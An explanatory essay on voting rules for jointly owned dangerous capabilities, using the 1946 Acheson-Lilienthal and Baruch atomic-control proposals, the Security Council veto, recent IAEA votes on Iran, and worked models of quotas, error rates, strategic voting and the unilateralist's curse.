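# Decision rules for jointly owned dangerous capabilities: veto, majority and automatic triggers

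## What owners of a shared dangerous capability have to decide

A decision rule for a jointly owned capability is the condition its owners must meet before they may use, stop, share or change it. Such rules matter most when several states own something that could do great harm, such as a stock of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium used in bombs), a missile shield or a powerful AI system. The condition is usually a required number of votes. Some international bodies act only when every member agrees, others when a majority does, and some give their members unequal votes.

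An early plan for sharing a dangerous capability shows why the number is hard to choose. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by advisers to the American government, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The plan would give the Authority the world's uranium and thorium, and every plant that could make bomb material. Because the plants had to be located in some country, the report proposed spreading them among many.

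Suppose that the Authority runs a reactor in one member state, and that this state's soldiers seize the plant and its plutonium and send the foreign engineers home. The advisers did not expect the Authority to hold its plants against the host's army, and they wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". They relied instead on other nations having similar plants on their own soil, and on the host needing a year or more to make enough weapons to matter in a war. They wrote that interference with an international plant would be the clearest possible sign that nations must act at once.

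The owners have to decide how to respond to a seizure and who can order the response. The Authority's director might cancel the host's leases of reactor fuel. The Security Council might vote for a blockade. Neighbouring countries might send in troops without asking anyone, since the advisers expected a seizure to leave other nations free to respond "either alone or in concert". If there is a vote, the owners must also decide whether the host takes part. The advisers thought it premature to settle these questions before nations had negotiated a charter. Even on the less serious matter of redrawing the line between dangerous and safe activities, they foresaw "close questions" about which issues must go to individual nations, which to a body like the Security Council, and which the Authority's own administrators could settle.

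### The separate decisions

A seizure calls for a string of decisions, and the owners can attach a different rule to each.

| Decision | At the atomic plant | If the owners decide nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Running the capability | Which mines to work, how much plutonium to keep in store | Staff carry on under their old instructions |
| Inspecting | Whether to send engineers to a suspicious site | The site stays unseen |
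| Finding a breach | Whether the soldiers' entry counts as a seizure | The record shows no breach |
| Punishing | Whether to blockade or attack the host | The host keeps the plant |
| Using the capability | Whether to turn the Authority's own material into weapons | The material stays in store |
| Stopping its use | Whether to shut a reactor down or call off an attack | The reactor runs, the attack goes on |
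| Changing the rules | Whether a new discovery makes a "safe" process dangerous | The old line stands |

The advisers left most running decisions to the Authority's staff, so that governments would not have to vote on every shipment of ore. They compared the outside supervision they had in mind to the work of congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget. But they wanted the charter itself to include a plan for where plants would be located, because a neighbour may see a plant as a possible bomb factory even if an engineer considers the choice of site routine.

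*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also tried to make breaches as easy as possible to detect. Under its plan, anyone other than the international authority who mined uranium or built a large reactor would be breaking the law, whatever their purpose. The report argued that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to judge whether a lawful operation has an unlawful aim.

In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-backed nuclear inspectorate, declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). The finding rested on Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. It imposed no penalty and did not refer the case to the Security Council. Referral required a second resolution, which the board passed only in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The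 Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. Any new UN sanctions would require a third decision, by the Security Council under a different voting rule.

Owners need separate rules for using a weapon and for stopping its use, because a veto over the first makes the weapon harder to fire, while a veto over the second makes it harder to stop. If any one of ten owners can halt an operation, continuing it requires the agreement of all ten.

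Owners also have to decide how the rules can be changed, because a quota that is hard to meet protects no one if an easier vote can lower it. Amendments to the UN Charter need ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, but no single state can block a conference to review the Charter. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one.

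### Quotas, vetoes and defaults

The quota, k, is the number of owners, out of n, who must agree to a decision. A simple majority is the smallest number above half, so six of eleven. A supermajority is a quota between a simple majority and n, and unanimity is a quota of n. A veto is a single owner's power to stop what the others want, and under unanimity every owner has one. Under any lower quota, it takes n − k + 1 owners to block a decision by withholding their votes. With eleven owners, it takes six to block under a simple majority and four under a two-thirds rule.

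Owners who set a quota also have to decide what it is a share of. In the IAEA vote of June 2025, 19 members voted for the resolution, a large majority of the 22 who voted for or against but barely more than half of the board's 35 seats. If the rule had required two thirds of all seats, or 24 votes, an abstention would have had the same effect as a vote against. That resolution would have failed, and the one of September 2026 would have fallen one vote short.

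In weighted voting, the owners have unequal votes, for example in proportion to the money they put in. Weights can create a veto that isn't written in any treaty. If one owner holds 40 votes of 100 and a decision needs 61, nothing passes without that owner. A bloc of owners who reliably vote together, with enough votes to pass decisions, can run the capability for its own ends, which is what "capture" means here.

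Owners can also decide in advance by adopting an automatic trigger, a rule under which a defined event leads to action without a new vote. The 1946 plan included only part of such a rule. The advisers wanted danger signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid", but they left the response to the nations that saw the signal.

The default is what happens if the owners reach no decision, and in every row of the table above it favours somebody. The host of the seized plant, for example, needs no votes, because a deadlock leaves its soldiers where they are. Owners can reverse a default so that action follows unless a vote stops it. The Security Council did this for its sanctions on Iran, with a mechanism called snapback.

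### Two errors, and the clock

Any of these rules can fail in two ways. They can lead to wrongful action, which is using the capability or punishing someone when that was not warranted, or to wrongful inaction, which is failing to act when action was warranted. Whether action was warranted depends on the facts, whatever the voting procedure. All ten of ten owners could agree to bomb a reactor that the host's soldiers had entered only to put out a fire, and the bombing would still be wrongful.

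Acting too late can be as bad as not acting. The host of the seized plant needs a year or more to build a useful number of weapons, so the other owners have that long to respond. If they reach their quota of votes in the fourteenth month, they may be no better off than if the vote had failed. Some dangers leave far less time, so the same quota can be tolerable for one capability and useless for another.

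In the Iranian case, fifteen months passed between the separate votes on the finding and the referral, longer than the year the advisers of 1946 had counted on. Gulf News' *Move seen as symbolic as Russia, China poised to block new sanctions* reports that by the time of the referral, inspectors had been without access to key sites since the war of June 2025, and the fate of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was uncertain. A quicker referral might have changed none of this, because Israel began bombing the day after the board's first vote.

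### The Security Council's voting rule

Much of the argument about vetoes over dangerous capabilities concerns one sentence of the UN Charter, Article 27(3). The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Security Council's early practice, reproduces the text as it stood in 1946, when the Council had eleven members. Procedural decisions required any seven votes. All other decisions required "an affirmative vote of seven members including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The permanent members were China, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union, whose seat Russia now holds. An amendment in force since August 1965 enlarged the Council to fifteen members and raised the required votes from seven to nine, but kept the requirement for the permanent members' concurring votes. The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* gives the current text and explains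 that, in practice, a permanent member can block a decision by voting against it but not by abstaining.

The rule therefore combines a quota with a veto for each of five members. To act in 1946, those five also needed the votes of two of the six other members, and today they need four of ten. Five of the other members could block a decision in 1946 if they all withheld their votes, and today it takes seven.

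The governments that sponsored the 1945 San Francisco conference, where delegates settled the UN Charter, defended the Security Council's voting formula as less restrictive than the rule in the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Every member of the League's Council had a veto over matters of substance. The sponsors added that the great powers could not be expected to take on a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

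The sponsors also drew the line between procedural matters and substantive ones, which are subject to veto. No single member can prevent the Council from discussing a dispute, but the sponsors put investigations under the veto because an investigation might begin a "chain of events" that ends in enforcement. They held that if members disagree about whether a matter is procedural, that question can be vetoed too. In practice the Council has sometimes been less strict. In July 1946 it voted nine to one to invite Canada to join its debate on the first report of the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union voted against, maintaining that the matter was substantive, but the invitation stood.

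Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers peaceful settlement, and under one paragraph on regional arrangements. Enforcement falls under Chapter VII, so the rule does not apply to it. If the state that seized the atomic plant were a permanent member, it would have to abstain when the Council voted on recommending talks, but it could veto a blockade of its own ports.

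The rule decided a vote on 17 September 2026 on a United States proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour, two more than the quota, and two abstained. The draft failed because the two votes against it came from Russia and China (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

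### Obedience

A decision rule protects the owners of a shared dangerous capability only if they obey it or physically cannot get around it.

In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, the economists Maggi and Morelli (2003) start from the fact that nobody can force a government to comply with a vote it has lost. In their model, a joint action brings each member a benefit, but only if all take part, and it burdens some members more than others. Suppose there are two members, the benefit is 1 for each, and the burden is 0.5 for the willing member and 1.2 for the reluctant one. If both act, the willing member gains 0.5 and the reluctant one loses 0.2, for a combined gain of 0.3. If they chose the voting rule before knowing which of them would be reluctant, they would therefore agree that one vote in favour is enough. But after losing the vote, the reluctant member can avoid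 the 0.2 loss by staying out, so it will comply only if it expects to lose more than that from the end of future cooperation.

From this, Maggi and Morelli derive a difference in kind between unanimity and every lower quota. Under unanimity, members only have to coordinate, since each has already agreed. A majority rule also requires outvoted members to comply, which they do if they care enough about future votes. When they care only moderately, the best arrangement is unanimity for high-stakes issues and majority for low-stakes ones. The assumption that everyone must take part fits a blockade, which one open border can spoil, much better than an air strike, which a few states can carry out alone. Members in the model are also alike before the vote, whereas the owner with the reactor on its soil knows from the start that it may one day be accused.

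The advisers of 1946 relied mostly on physical arrangements: small stocks, plants spread out to keep a balance, and fissile material "denatured" to make it unsuitable for bombs. A lock that opens only when several owners turn their keys is another such arrangement. These measures gain time or block a step, and they keep working after an owner stops caring about the vote.

### Paralysis, capture and error

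The usual objection to vetoes and high voting quotas is that they lead to paralysis. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch insisted that no nation have a veto over punishment for atomic violations (Kihss, 1946). Eighty years later, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told AFP that the referral of Iran to the Security Council was "an exercise in futility", since Russia and China were likely to block whatever followed.

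Owners also fear that a hostile majority will control the joint body. The Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko told the Security Council in March 1947 that the proposed atomic authority would have a majority on whose goodwill his country could not count. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947) reports him as saying that the Soviet Union would not hand "the fate of its national economy" to such a body. The legal scholars Posner and Sykes describe the general tradeoff in a passage that appears in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. They say that a higher required majority makes decisions harder to reach, because more states must agree, but reduces exploitation, because fewer states can be outvoted.

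An automatic trigger leaves no vote for one state to block or a bloc to win, but the risk is that it acts when it shouldn't. A rule that ordered a blockade as soon as foreign soldiers entered an Authority plant would spare the owners a year of argument, but it would also order the blockade if the director had asked the soldiers to guard the plant against saboteurs.

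## How the two errors change as more votes are required

Requiring more votes makes wrongful action rarer and wrongful inaction more common. The two errors change at different rates, and the difference becomes large near unanimity, as a small example shows.

Suppose five states jointly own a weapon, and an alarm indicates that someone is building an illegal bomb factory. Each owner studies the evidence and votes for or against an attack. An owner votes to attack with probability 0.8 if the threat is real and 0.2 if it is not. The owners judge independently, so one owner's mistake does not make another's more likely.

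With a quota of three, the owners act if three, four or all five of them favour action. When the threat is real, the probability that exactly three do is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.48%, because there are ten ways to pick three owners out of five. The probability of exactly four is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 40.96%, and the probability of all five is 0.8⁵, or 32.77%. These add up to 94.2%, so the owners miss 5.8% of real threats. When the threat is false, 0.8 and 0.2 change places in the calculation, so the owners attack 5.8% of the time.

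With a quota of four, they miss 26.3% of real threats and act on 0.67% of false ones. If all five must agree, they miss 67.2% and act on 0.03%. Going from three votes to four adds 20.5 percentage points of missed threats and removes 5.1 points of wrongful attacks, a ratio of about four to one. Going from four to five adds 41 points of missed threats and removes 0.64 points of wrongful attacks, a ratio of about 64 to one.

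Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does and how often alarms are false. Let R be the harm of wrongful action divided by the harm of wrongful inaction, multiplied by the odds that an alarm is false. If nine alarms in ten are false (odds of 9 to 1) and wrongful action does twice the harm of wrongful inaction, R is 9 × 2, or 18.

The votes are evidence about the threat. Each vote for action is four times as likely if the threat is real as if it is false, and each vote against is four times as likely if the threat is false. With exactly k votes for action, the evidence ratio is 4^(2k−5). The owners should act when this ratio exceeds R.

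| Votes needed | Real threats missed | False threats acted on | Evidence ratio at that number of votes | Best quota when R lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 67.2% | 1/64 | 1/1,024 and 1/64 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.67% | 26.3% | 1/4 | 1/64 and 1/4 |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4 | 1/4 and 4 |
| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 0.67% | 64 | 4 and 64 |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.03% | 1,024 | 64 and 1,024 |

Unanimity is best only when R lies between 64 and 1,024. Below 64, four votes are enough evidence to justify using the weapon. Above 1,024, even five votes are too little evidence, and the owners would do best never to use it.

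If half of all alarms are real, unanimity makes sense only for owners who think a wrongful attack is at least 64 times as bad as a missed threat. That ratio may be right for a nuclear strike, but it is hard to believe for a blockade that the owners can lift the next week. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, R is 99 even when the two errors are equally bad, which is high enough to justify unanimity. A decision to halt an attack needs a separate calculation. If a needless halt does a tenth of the harm of failing to stop a mistaken attack, and the attack is as likely to be justified as mistaken, two votes out of five should be enough to halt it.

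### Larger groups and shared mistakes

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives the general form of this calculation for committees that accept or reject projects. By its formula, unanimity is best once R reaches q^(n−1) × r. Here q is the rate at which a member votes yes to good projects divided by the rate at which they vote yes to bad ones, and r is the same ratio for no votes. For the five owners, q is 4 and r is 1/4, so the threshold is again 4⁴ × 1/4 = 64.

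They also found that the best quota rises as a committee grows, but by less than the number of new members. When members are equally prone to both errors, it rises by one vote for every two members added. In the five-owner example, this happens because the evidence depends on the margin of votes for action over votes against, not on the size of the group. If R is 100, the owners need a margin of five, which means five votes out of five, ten out of fifteen or fifteen out of twenty-five.

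If ten votes out of fifteen were required, the members would miss 6.1% of real threats and act on about 0.01% of false ones. Both rates are lower than under unanimity among five. If all fifteen had to agree, they would miss 96.5% of real threats. A treaty that requires unanimity therefore becomes stricter each time a state joins, even if its text stays the same.

More owners help only if they judge independently. Allies often read the same satellite pictures, and a single forged document can mislead them all. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* analyses an ancient safeguard against this danger. In the Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, a unanimous vote to convict acquitted the accused. In Dewan's model, there is a small chance that an outside power controls all the judges, who then convict unanimously whether or not the accused is guilty, so a single dissent is evidence that the judges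 were free.

Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that a common influence makes all five owners vote for action regardless of the facts. By the same formula, the evidence ratio for five votes falls from 1,024 to about 62, slightly below the 64 for four. If four votes are too weak to justify an attack, then five are too, so unanimity is not the best quota at any value of R. A forger who knew this could try to arrange one dissent, but Dewan argues that any verdict short of unanimity is harder for a captor to produce. The model covers only pressure towards conviction. A forgery that hid a real threat from all five owners would make a unanimous vote against action equally suspect.

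### Hostile owners and blocs

Some owners may vote for their own ends whatever the evidence. Under a quota of k votes, a group of n owners can withstand k − 1 hostile owners trying to force an action, or n − k trying to block one. The two numbers add up to n − 1 under every quota, so a higher quota gives more protection against forced action and equally less against blocking. Only adding owners increases the total. For example, five owners with a quota of three can withstand two hostile owners trying to force an attack, or two trying to block one. With a quota of four the numbers are three and one, and under unanimity they are four and none.

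Hostile owners can also exploit other owners' honest mistakes, so they do damage well before there are enough of them to act alone. Each cell in the table below gives the share of real threats missed, then the share of false threats acted on.

| Who the five owners are | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 5.8% / 5.8% | 26.3% / 0.67% | 67.2% / 0.03% |
| One always votes for action | 2.7% / 18.1% | 18.1% / 2.7% | 59.0% / 0.16% |
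| One always votes against | 18.1% / 2.7% | 59.0% / 0.16% | 100% / 0% |
| Three share one judgment | 20% / 20% | 23.2% / 7.2% | 48.8% / 0.8% |

The last row describes a bloc of three whose leading member makes an honest judgment for all of them. Under a quota of three, the other two owners' votes never change the outcome, so the group's decisions are no more accurate than a single state's. Under a quota of four, the bloc needs one outsider to agree, but wrongful attacks are still more than ten times as common as among independent owners. The bloc also makes a high quota easier to reach, so fewer real threats go unanswered.

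A hostile bloc of three is worse because it can force action under a quota of three and block action under any quota of three or more. Under a quota of four, the bloc can force action only if at least one of the other two owners is mistaken, which happens in 36% of false alarms. Under unanimity, both must be mistaken, which happens in 4%. No quota protects five owners from both forcing and blocking by a bloc of three. A group needs at least 2b + 1 members to withstand b hostile owners in both directions, so withstanding three takes seven members and a quota of four.

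### Unequal and strategic voters

Real owners differ in how well they can judge a threat, because some have spy satellites and others rely on news reports. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the best rule for a group whose members share a goal but differ in skill. Each vote is weighted according to the member's accuracy, and the group acts when the total weight in favour passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how likely each situation is and how much harm each error would do, the same two factors that make up R.

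In *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) explain that a member's weight is the logarithm of a measure of how informative the member's opinion is. For an owner equally accurate about real and false threats, this is the logarithm of its odds of being right. If an owner who is right 80% of the time has one vote, an owner who is right 95% of the time should have 2.1 votes, one who is right 60% of the time should have 0.3, and one who is guessing should have none. A government seems unlikely to sign a treaty that rates its judgment at 0.3 of a vote, and weights based on money or population are easier to agree on than weights based on competence.

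So far we have assumed that each owner votes according to its own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that strategic voters have reason not to when a jury must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict, so a juror with doubts should reason as if they had. The evidence implied by those votes may outweigh the doubts. If many jurors reason this way, a unanimous verdict no longer means that each juror found the evidence convincing.

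The five owners face the same problem. Suppose that R is 1 and all five must vote for action. A doubter, meaning an owner whose evidence points to a false alarm, knows that its vote matters only if the other four vote for action. If those four voted honestly, their votes would give an evidence ratio of 256. The doubter's own evidence divides this by four, which leaves 64, far more than the 1 needed to justify an attack. The doubter should therefore vote for action. But because other doubters may do the same, votes for action become weaker evidence. In equilibrium, each doubter votes for action about 56% of the time.

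The owners then miss 37.2% of real threats and act on 11.1% of false ones. Both rates are worse than the 5.8% they would get from an honest majority vote. With fifteen owners, the share of false threats they act on rises to 14.2%, in line with Feddersen and Pesendorfer's finding that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, an experiment with groups of three and six people, supports Feddersen and Pesendorfer's account of individual behaviour. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, but the group decisions departed from the theory. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer by adding mistrials and communication between jurors, which matter even more to governments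 that can talk for weeks before they vote. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* adds a case in which members have a personal stake in how they vote. A foreign minister who must defend a vote for war at home has such a stake. Under majority rule, members can leave the unpleasant vote to others, whereas unanimity makes them share the responsibility equally, which can encourage them to tell each other the truth.

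Strategic voting also matters less when the owners have chosen the right quota. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich proved that the best quota is the same whether members vote honestly, strategically or in a mix of the two. If R is 200, unanimity is the best quota for the five owners. An owner with doubts then has no reason to hide them, because counting its own evidence leaves a total of 64, which is below 200. The jury problem arises when a group requires more votes than the stakes justify.

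### When one owner is enough

A quota of one means that any owner may act alone. In the five-owner example, this leads to action on 67.2% of false threats. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Several people want what is best for everyone, and each can take a step that affects them all. Each acts if the step seems good, so the most optimistic person decides for the rest. In the paper's model, each person's estimate of the step's value contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single person will mistake the step for a good one about 16% of the time, but at least one of five people will do so about 58% of the time.

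Bostrom and colleagues point out that the most pessimistic owner decides under unanimity, just as the most optimistic decides when anyone can act alone. They suggest that people in such a position should hold a majority vote and respect its result. In their five-person model, this does almost as well as letting someone who knows the true value decide. People who cannot communicate can each require a higher estimate before acting alone. If the true value is equally likely to be good or bad, and varies as much as the errors in people's estimates, two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1.

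The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw in agents who allow for their own fallibility. With five owners, one who sees signs of a real threat should sometimes hold back, because its action matters only if the other four hold back. When R is 1, owners who reason this way cut wrongful attacks from 67.2% to 37.2%, but they also miss 11.1% of real threats. Both errors would still be much less common under a majority vote.

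Bostrom and colleagues also consider the historical case for lone action. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most others with the same access would presumably have refused. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. Neither point is very reassuring when the action is an irreversible attack.

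### When owners want different amounts

One example is cooling the planet by using aircraft to spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, which could block about 1% of sunlight. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Weitzman (2015) estimates the cost at around eight billion dollars a year, which a single medium-sized country could afford. He calls such a country a "free driver", in contrast to a free rider, which leaves others to pay for cutting emissions.

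His voters agree on the facts, unlike the five owners, but want different things. A country suffering from heat may want a thick sunshade of particles, and a cold one none at all. Each country i has a preferred level, x. If the actual level y is higher, each of its citizens loses λ(y − x). If it is lower, each loses (1 − λ)(x − y). When λ is above one half, a citizen loses more from an excess than from an equal shortfall. If nobody governs the sunshade, the country that wants the most sets the level for everyone, because the others cannot easily remove particles from the sky.

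Weitzman then asked which level makes the total loss smallest. If the level rises slightly, every citizen who already has enough loses λ per unit, and every citizen who wants more gains 1 − λ per unit. If a share s wants more, the increase reduces the total loss as long as s(1 − λ) > (1 − s)λ, which simplifies to s > λ. By the same reasoning, lowering the level reduces the total loss if the share who want less is greater than 1 − λ.

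This leads to a voting rule in which raising the level requires a share λ of the votes and lowering it requires only 1 − λ. Weitzman proved that a level minimises the total loss if and only if it beats or ties every other level under this rule.

Suppose five countries of equal population want levels of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10, and too much is three times as bad as too little, so λ is 3/4. A proposal to go from 0 to 2 gets 80% of the vote and passes. A proposal to go from 2 to 4 gets 60% and fails. Only one country wants to go back to 0, and its 20% falls short of the 25% needed. The level stays at 2, where the loss per citizen, summed over the five countries, is 5. At 10, the level the most eager country wants, the loss would be 21.

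Weitzman suggested the 3/4 threshold but called it somewhat arbitrary. He wrote that a more cautious person might prefer 4/5 and a less cautious one 2/3. He imagined a world assembly with votes in proportion to population. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people, so they could jointly block any increase and order any reduction.

If the cost ratio R is 3, the five owners should act on three votes and a group of twenty-five should act on thirteen, whereas Weitzman's rule would require nineteen of twenty-five. When owners share a goal, each vote is evidence about the right choice, and a bare majority of independent votes in a large group is already informative. If their interests differ, each vote against represents someone who will be harmed, and more evidence does not reduce that harm. Owners should therefore settle which kind of disagreement they expect before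 they argue about quotas.

Weitzman's result depends on everyone having the same two slopes, and he could offer no strong justification for that assumption. He asked whether the scheme was naive and answered "almost surely yes", because there are few precedents for binding international votes and he had no good explanation of why a country would join. His straight lines also fit some dangers badly. Ten times too much of a sunshade may do far more than ten times the harm, and a missile strike has no level that voters can lower afterwards. One advantage of the rule over agreements to cut emissions is that members need not first agree on who pays.

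### The cost of reaching agreement

All these calculations assume that voting takes no time or effort. In "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) asked what voting rule a person would choose if reaching agreement did take time and effort. They drew two curves. The first shows the harm the person expects from decisions others make against their interests. This harm is highest if any one member can act for the group, falls as the quota rises, and reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody would consent to being harmed. The second shows the time and effort spent bargaining, which rise with the quota. The best quota minimizes the sum of the two.

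Their example of a quota of one is a town where any resident can order street repairs at public expense. The resident gets all the benefit of a smooth street and pays only a small part of the bill, so the town spends far too much on its roads. A state that could order a joint missile strike on its own enemy would be in a similar position.

The second curve rises most steeply near unanimity. If five owners need four votes, the others can refuse an owner who demands a large favour for its support, because the fifth may ask for less. If they need all five, each owner can hold out for more because no other vote can replace its own. Buchanan and Tullock thought that the most stubborn owners would then gain the most, and that bargaining costs in a large group might approach infinity once failed deals were counted. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, concludes that dictatorship would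 be the most efficient rule if bargaining were the only cost.

They did not expect one quota to suit every decision. When a decision could take away someone's property, the first curve stays high until almost everyone must agree, and a person might rather do without collective action than accept a lower quota. For ordinary public services the danger is smaller, so the best quota is lower. By this reasoning, a joint authority could let a bare majority set its inspection timetable but require near-unanimity to seize a member's reactor. But the first curve includes only harm from what the group does. A unanimity rule that protects an owner from the other owners does not protect it from a neighbour who is building a bomb.

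### Time and disagreement

These calculations leave out the time needed to reach a decision. Suppose that all five owners will eventually agree to act, and that each takes thirty days on average to decide, with the same chance of deciding on any given day however long it has already taken. The third vote arrives after 23.5 days on average, and the fifth after 68.5. Communication adds further delay. Sah and Stiglitz observe that if members must inform each other in pairs, the time needed grows much faster than the membership. Increasing the number of owners from five to fifteen raises the number of such messages from 20 to 210.

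*On the Optimal Majority Rule* describes a similar trade-off in a model where proposals arrive at random. Requiring unanimity causes too much delay in large committees, while requiring too small a majority lets poor proposals through. But delay can also help if it brings new evidence. If the five owners vote once a month for six months, with fresh and independent evidence each time, unanimity misses 9.2% of real threats by the end and acts on 0.2% of false ones. A quota of three would by then have led to action on 30% of false threats, because each vote is another chance to make a mistake. Unanimity therefore blocks necessary action much less often when the owners have time to vote again. However, voting again won't change the mind of an owner who objects for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

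The five-owner example assumes that all the owners would agree on the right decision if they knew the facts. Suppose instead that half of all real threats come from an ally of one owner, and that this owner always votes against attacking its ally. By the other four owners' standards, a quota of three now misses 11.9% of real threats, and unanimity misses 83.6%. The fifth owner would not count all of those as mistakes, because it would consider a war against its ally wrongful however sound the intelligence, and would believe its vote had prevented one. Bostrom and colleagues note that some Security Council vetoes presumably reflect national interests, while others may reflect a different estimate of the common good. Delegates tend to appeal to the common good in both cases, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which error, if any, a veto has caused.

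## The 1946 dispute over punishing atomic violations without a veto

In the 1946 negotiations over atomic energy, the American delegates worried that a veto would protect a country caught building bombs, while the Soviet delegates worried that a majority of America's friends would punish the Soviet Union without good cause. The negotiations took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946 to propose a system of international control. Its twelve members were Canada and the eleven states then on the Security Council. On Soviet initiative, the Commission answered to the Security Council on matters of security, so any plan it adopted would go next to a body in which the Soviet Union had a veto.

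### A warning without a penalty

Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the two groups behind *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Their plan specified no punishment for violations and relied on danger signals that would "flash early enough to leave time" for other nations to respond, about a year if a plant were seized.

The advisers expected a seizure to end in war. One of them imagined the ruler of a fictional country, Ruritania, seizing an atomic plant. The other members would attack with ordinary weapons before he could finish a bomb, and their aircraft would strike the plant first. The advisers never discussed who would order such a war.

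OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, attributes this silence to the drafters' reluctance to propose terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. They also thought sanctions were not their responsibility. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of Acheson's committee, had told Lilienthal's advisers at the outset that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council. One adviser thought it would have been presumptuous for technical consultants to make recommendations on such a political subject.

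Bernard Baruch, the financier whom the American government chose to present its proposals, accepted most of the plan but objected that it lacked penalties for violations. He thought the advisers had designed only a warning system, which might give as little as three months' notice. He wanted penalties that no country could veto.

When Baruch's team met the two groups, every member of both opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought sanctions could not work in the political conditions of the time. Lilienthal granted that the plan provided only a warning, but he and Acheson replied that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch later asked the military chiefs for their views. Eisenhower and Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while Spaatz, the air force commander, supported them. By then Baruch had already pressed his case with the Secretary of State and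 won President Truman's approval, so the chiefs' views made little difference.

### Baruch's proposal

On 14 June 1946, Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, asked the Commission to write penalties into the treaty for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb
- seizing a plant or other property that the international authority owned or licensed
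- wilfully interfering with the authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one

He left the negotiators to decide the penalties, which could be as serious as the nations wished and should be "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". He also suggested that the United Nations could punish individuals, as the Allies were doing at Nuremberg.

Baruch then called for an exception to the permanent members' veto in the Security Council, for atomic energy alone. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the delegates.

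Fixing the penalties in advance would spare the Council an argument about what to do, and removing the veto would keep the accused from blocking the decision. Baruch's proposal still fell short of an automatic trigger, because someone would have to decide that a violation had taken place, and he did not say who.

He also proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the nations had set up "condign punishments". The United States would therefore keep its bombs if the delegates never settled the veto question.

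Baruch's main argument against a veto was the need for speed. "The bomb does not wait upon debate", he warned. He estimated that another country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch, but that once the authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He added that presumably no nation would start a war with a single bomb.

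These figures are a weaker argument against the veto than they look. Suppose that each of the Council's eleven members will eventually agree to act and takes thirty days on average to decide, like the five owners in the earlier example. Seven votes then arrive after 28 days on average. If the seven must include all five permanent members, the wait averages about 69 days. The longer wait matters if secret preparations have used up most of the year, but otherwise both delays fit easily within it.

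The difference is decisive when a permanent member is the violator or protects the violator, because that member will never vote for punishment. Baruch's argument depends much more on who would hold the veto than on how long the Council might debate. The Council later addressed the same problem differently, through the snapback of sanctions on Iran.

### What the Americans had wanted in 1945

A year earlier, the United States had insisted on a veto for itself. American officials working on the Charter could see that the veto would favor inaction just when the great powers disagreed most. They tried for a long time to find a formula that would let the Council override at least one permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not let others order American forces into an unknown future war, and nobody believed Congress would either.

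Baruch's staff had to explain why atomic energy was different. In their third memorandum to the Commission, which Baruch's associate Ferdinand Eberstadt presented, they classed almost every breach of the treaty as a serious threat to peace. The Security Council would decide on the response, with no veto. Lesser matters could go to the Council as procedural questions. They argued that great-power unanimity would remain intact because each state would join the arrangement freely.

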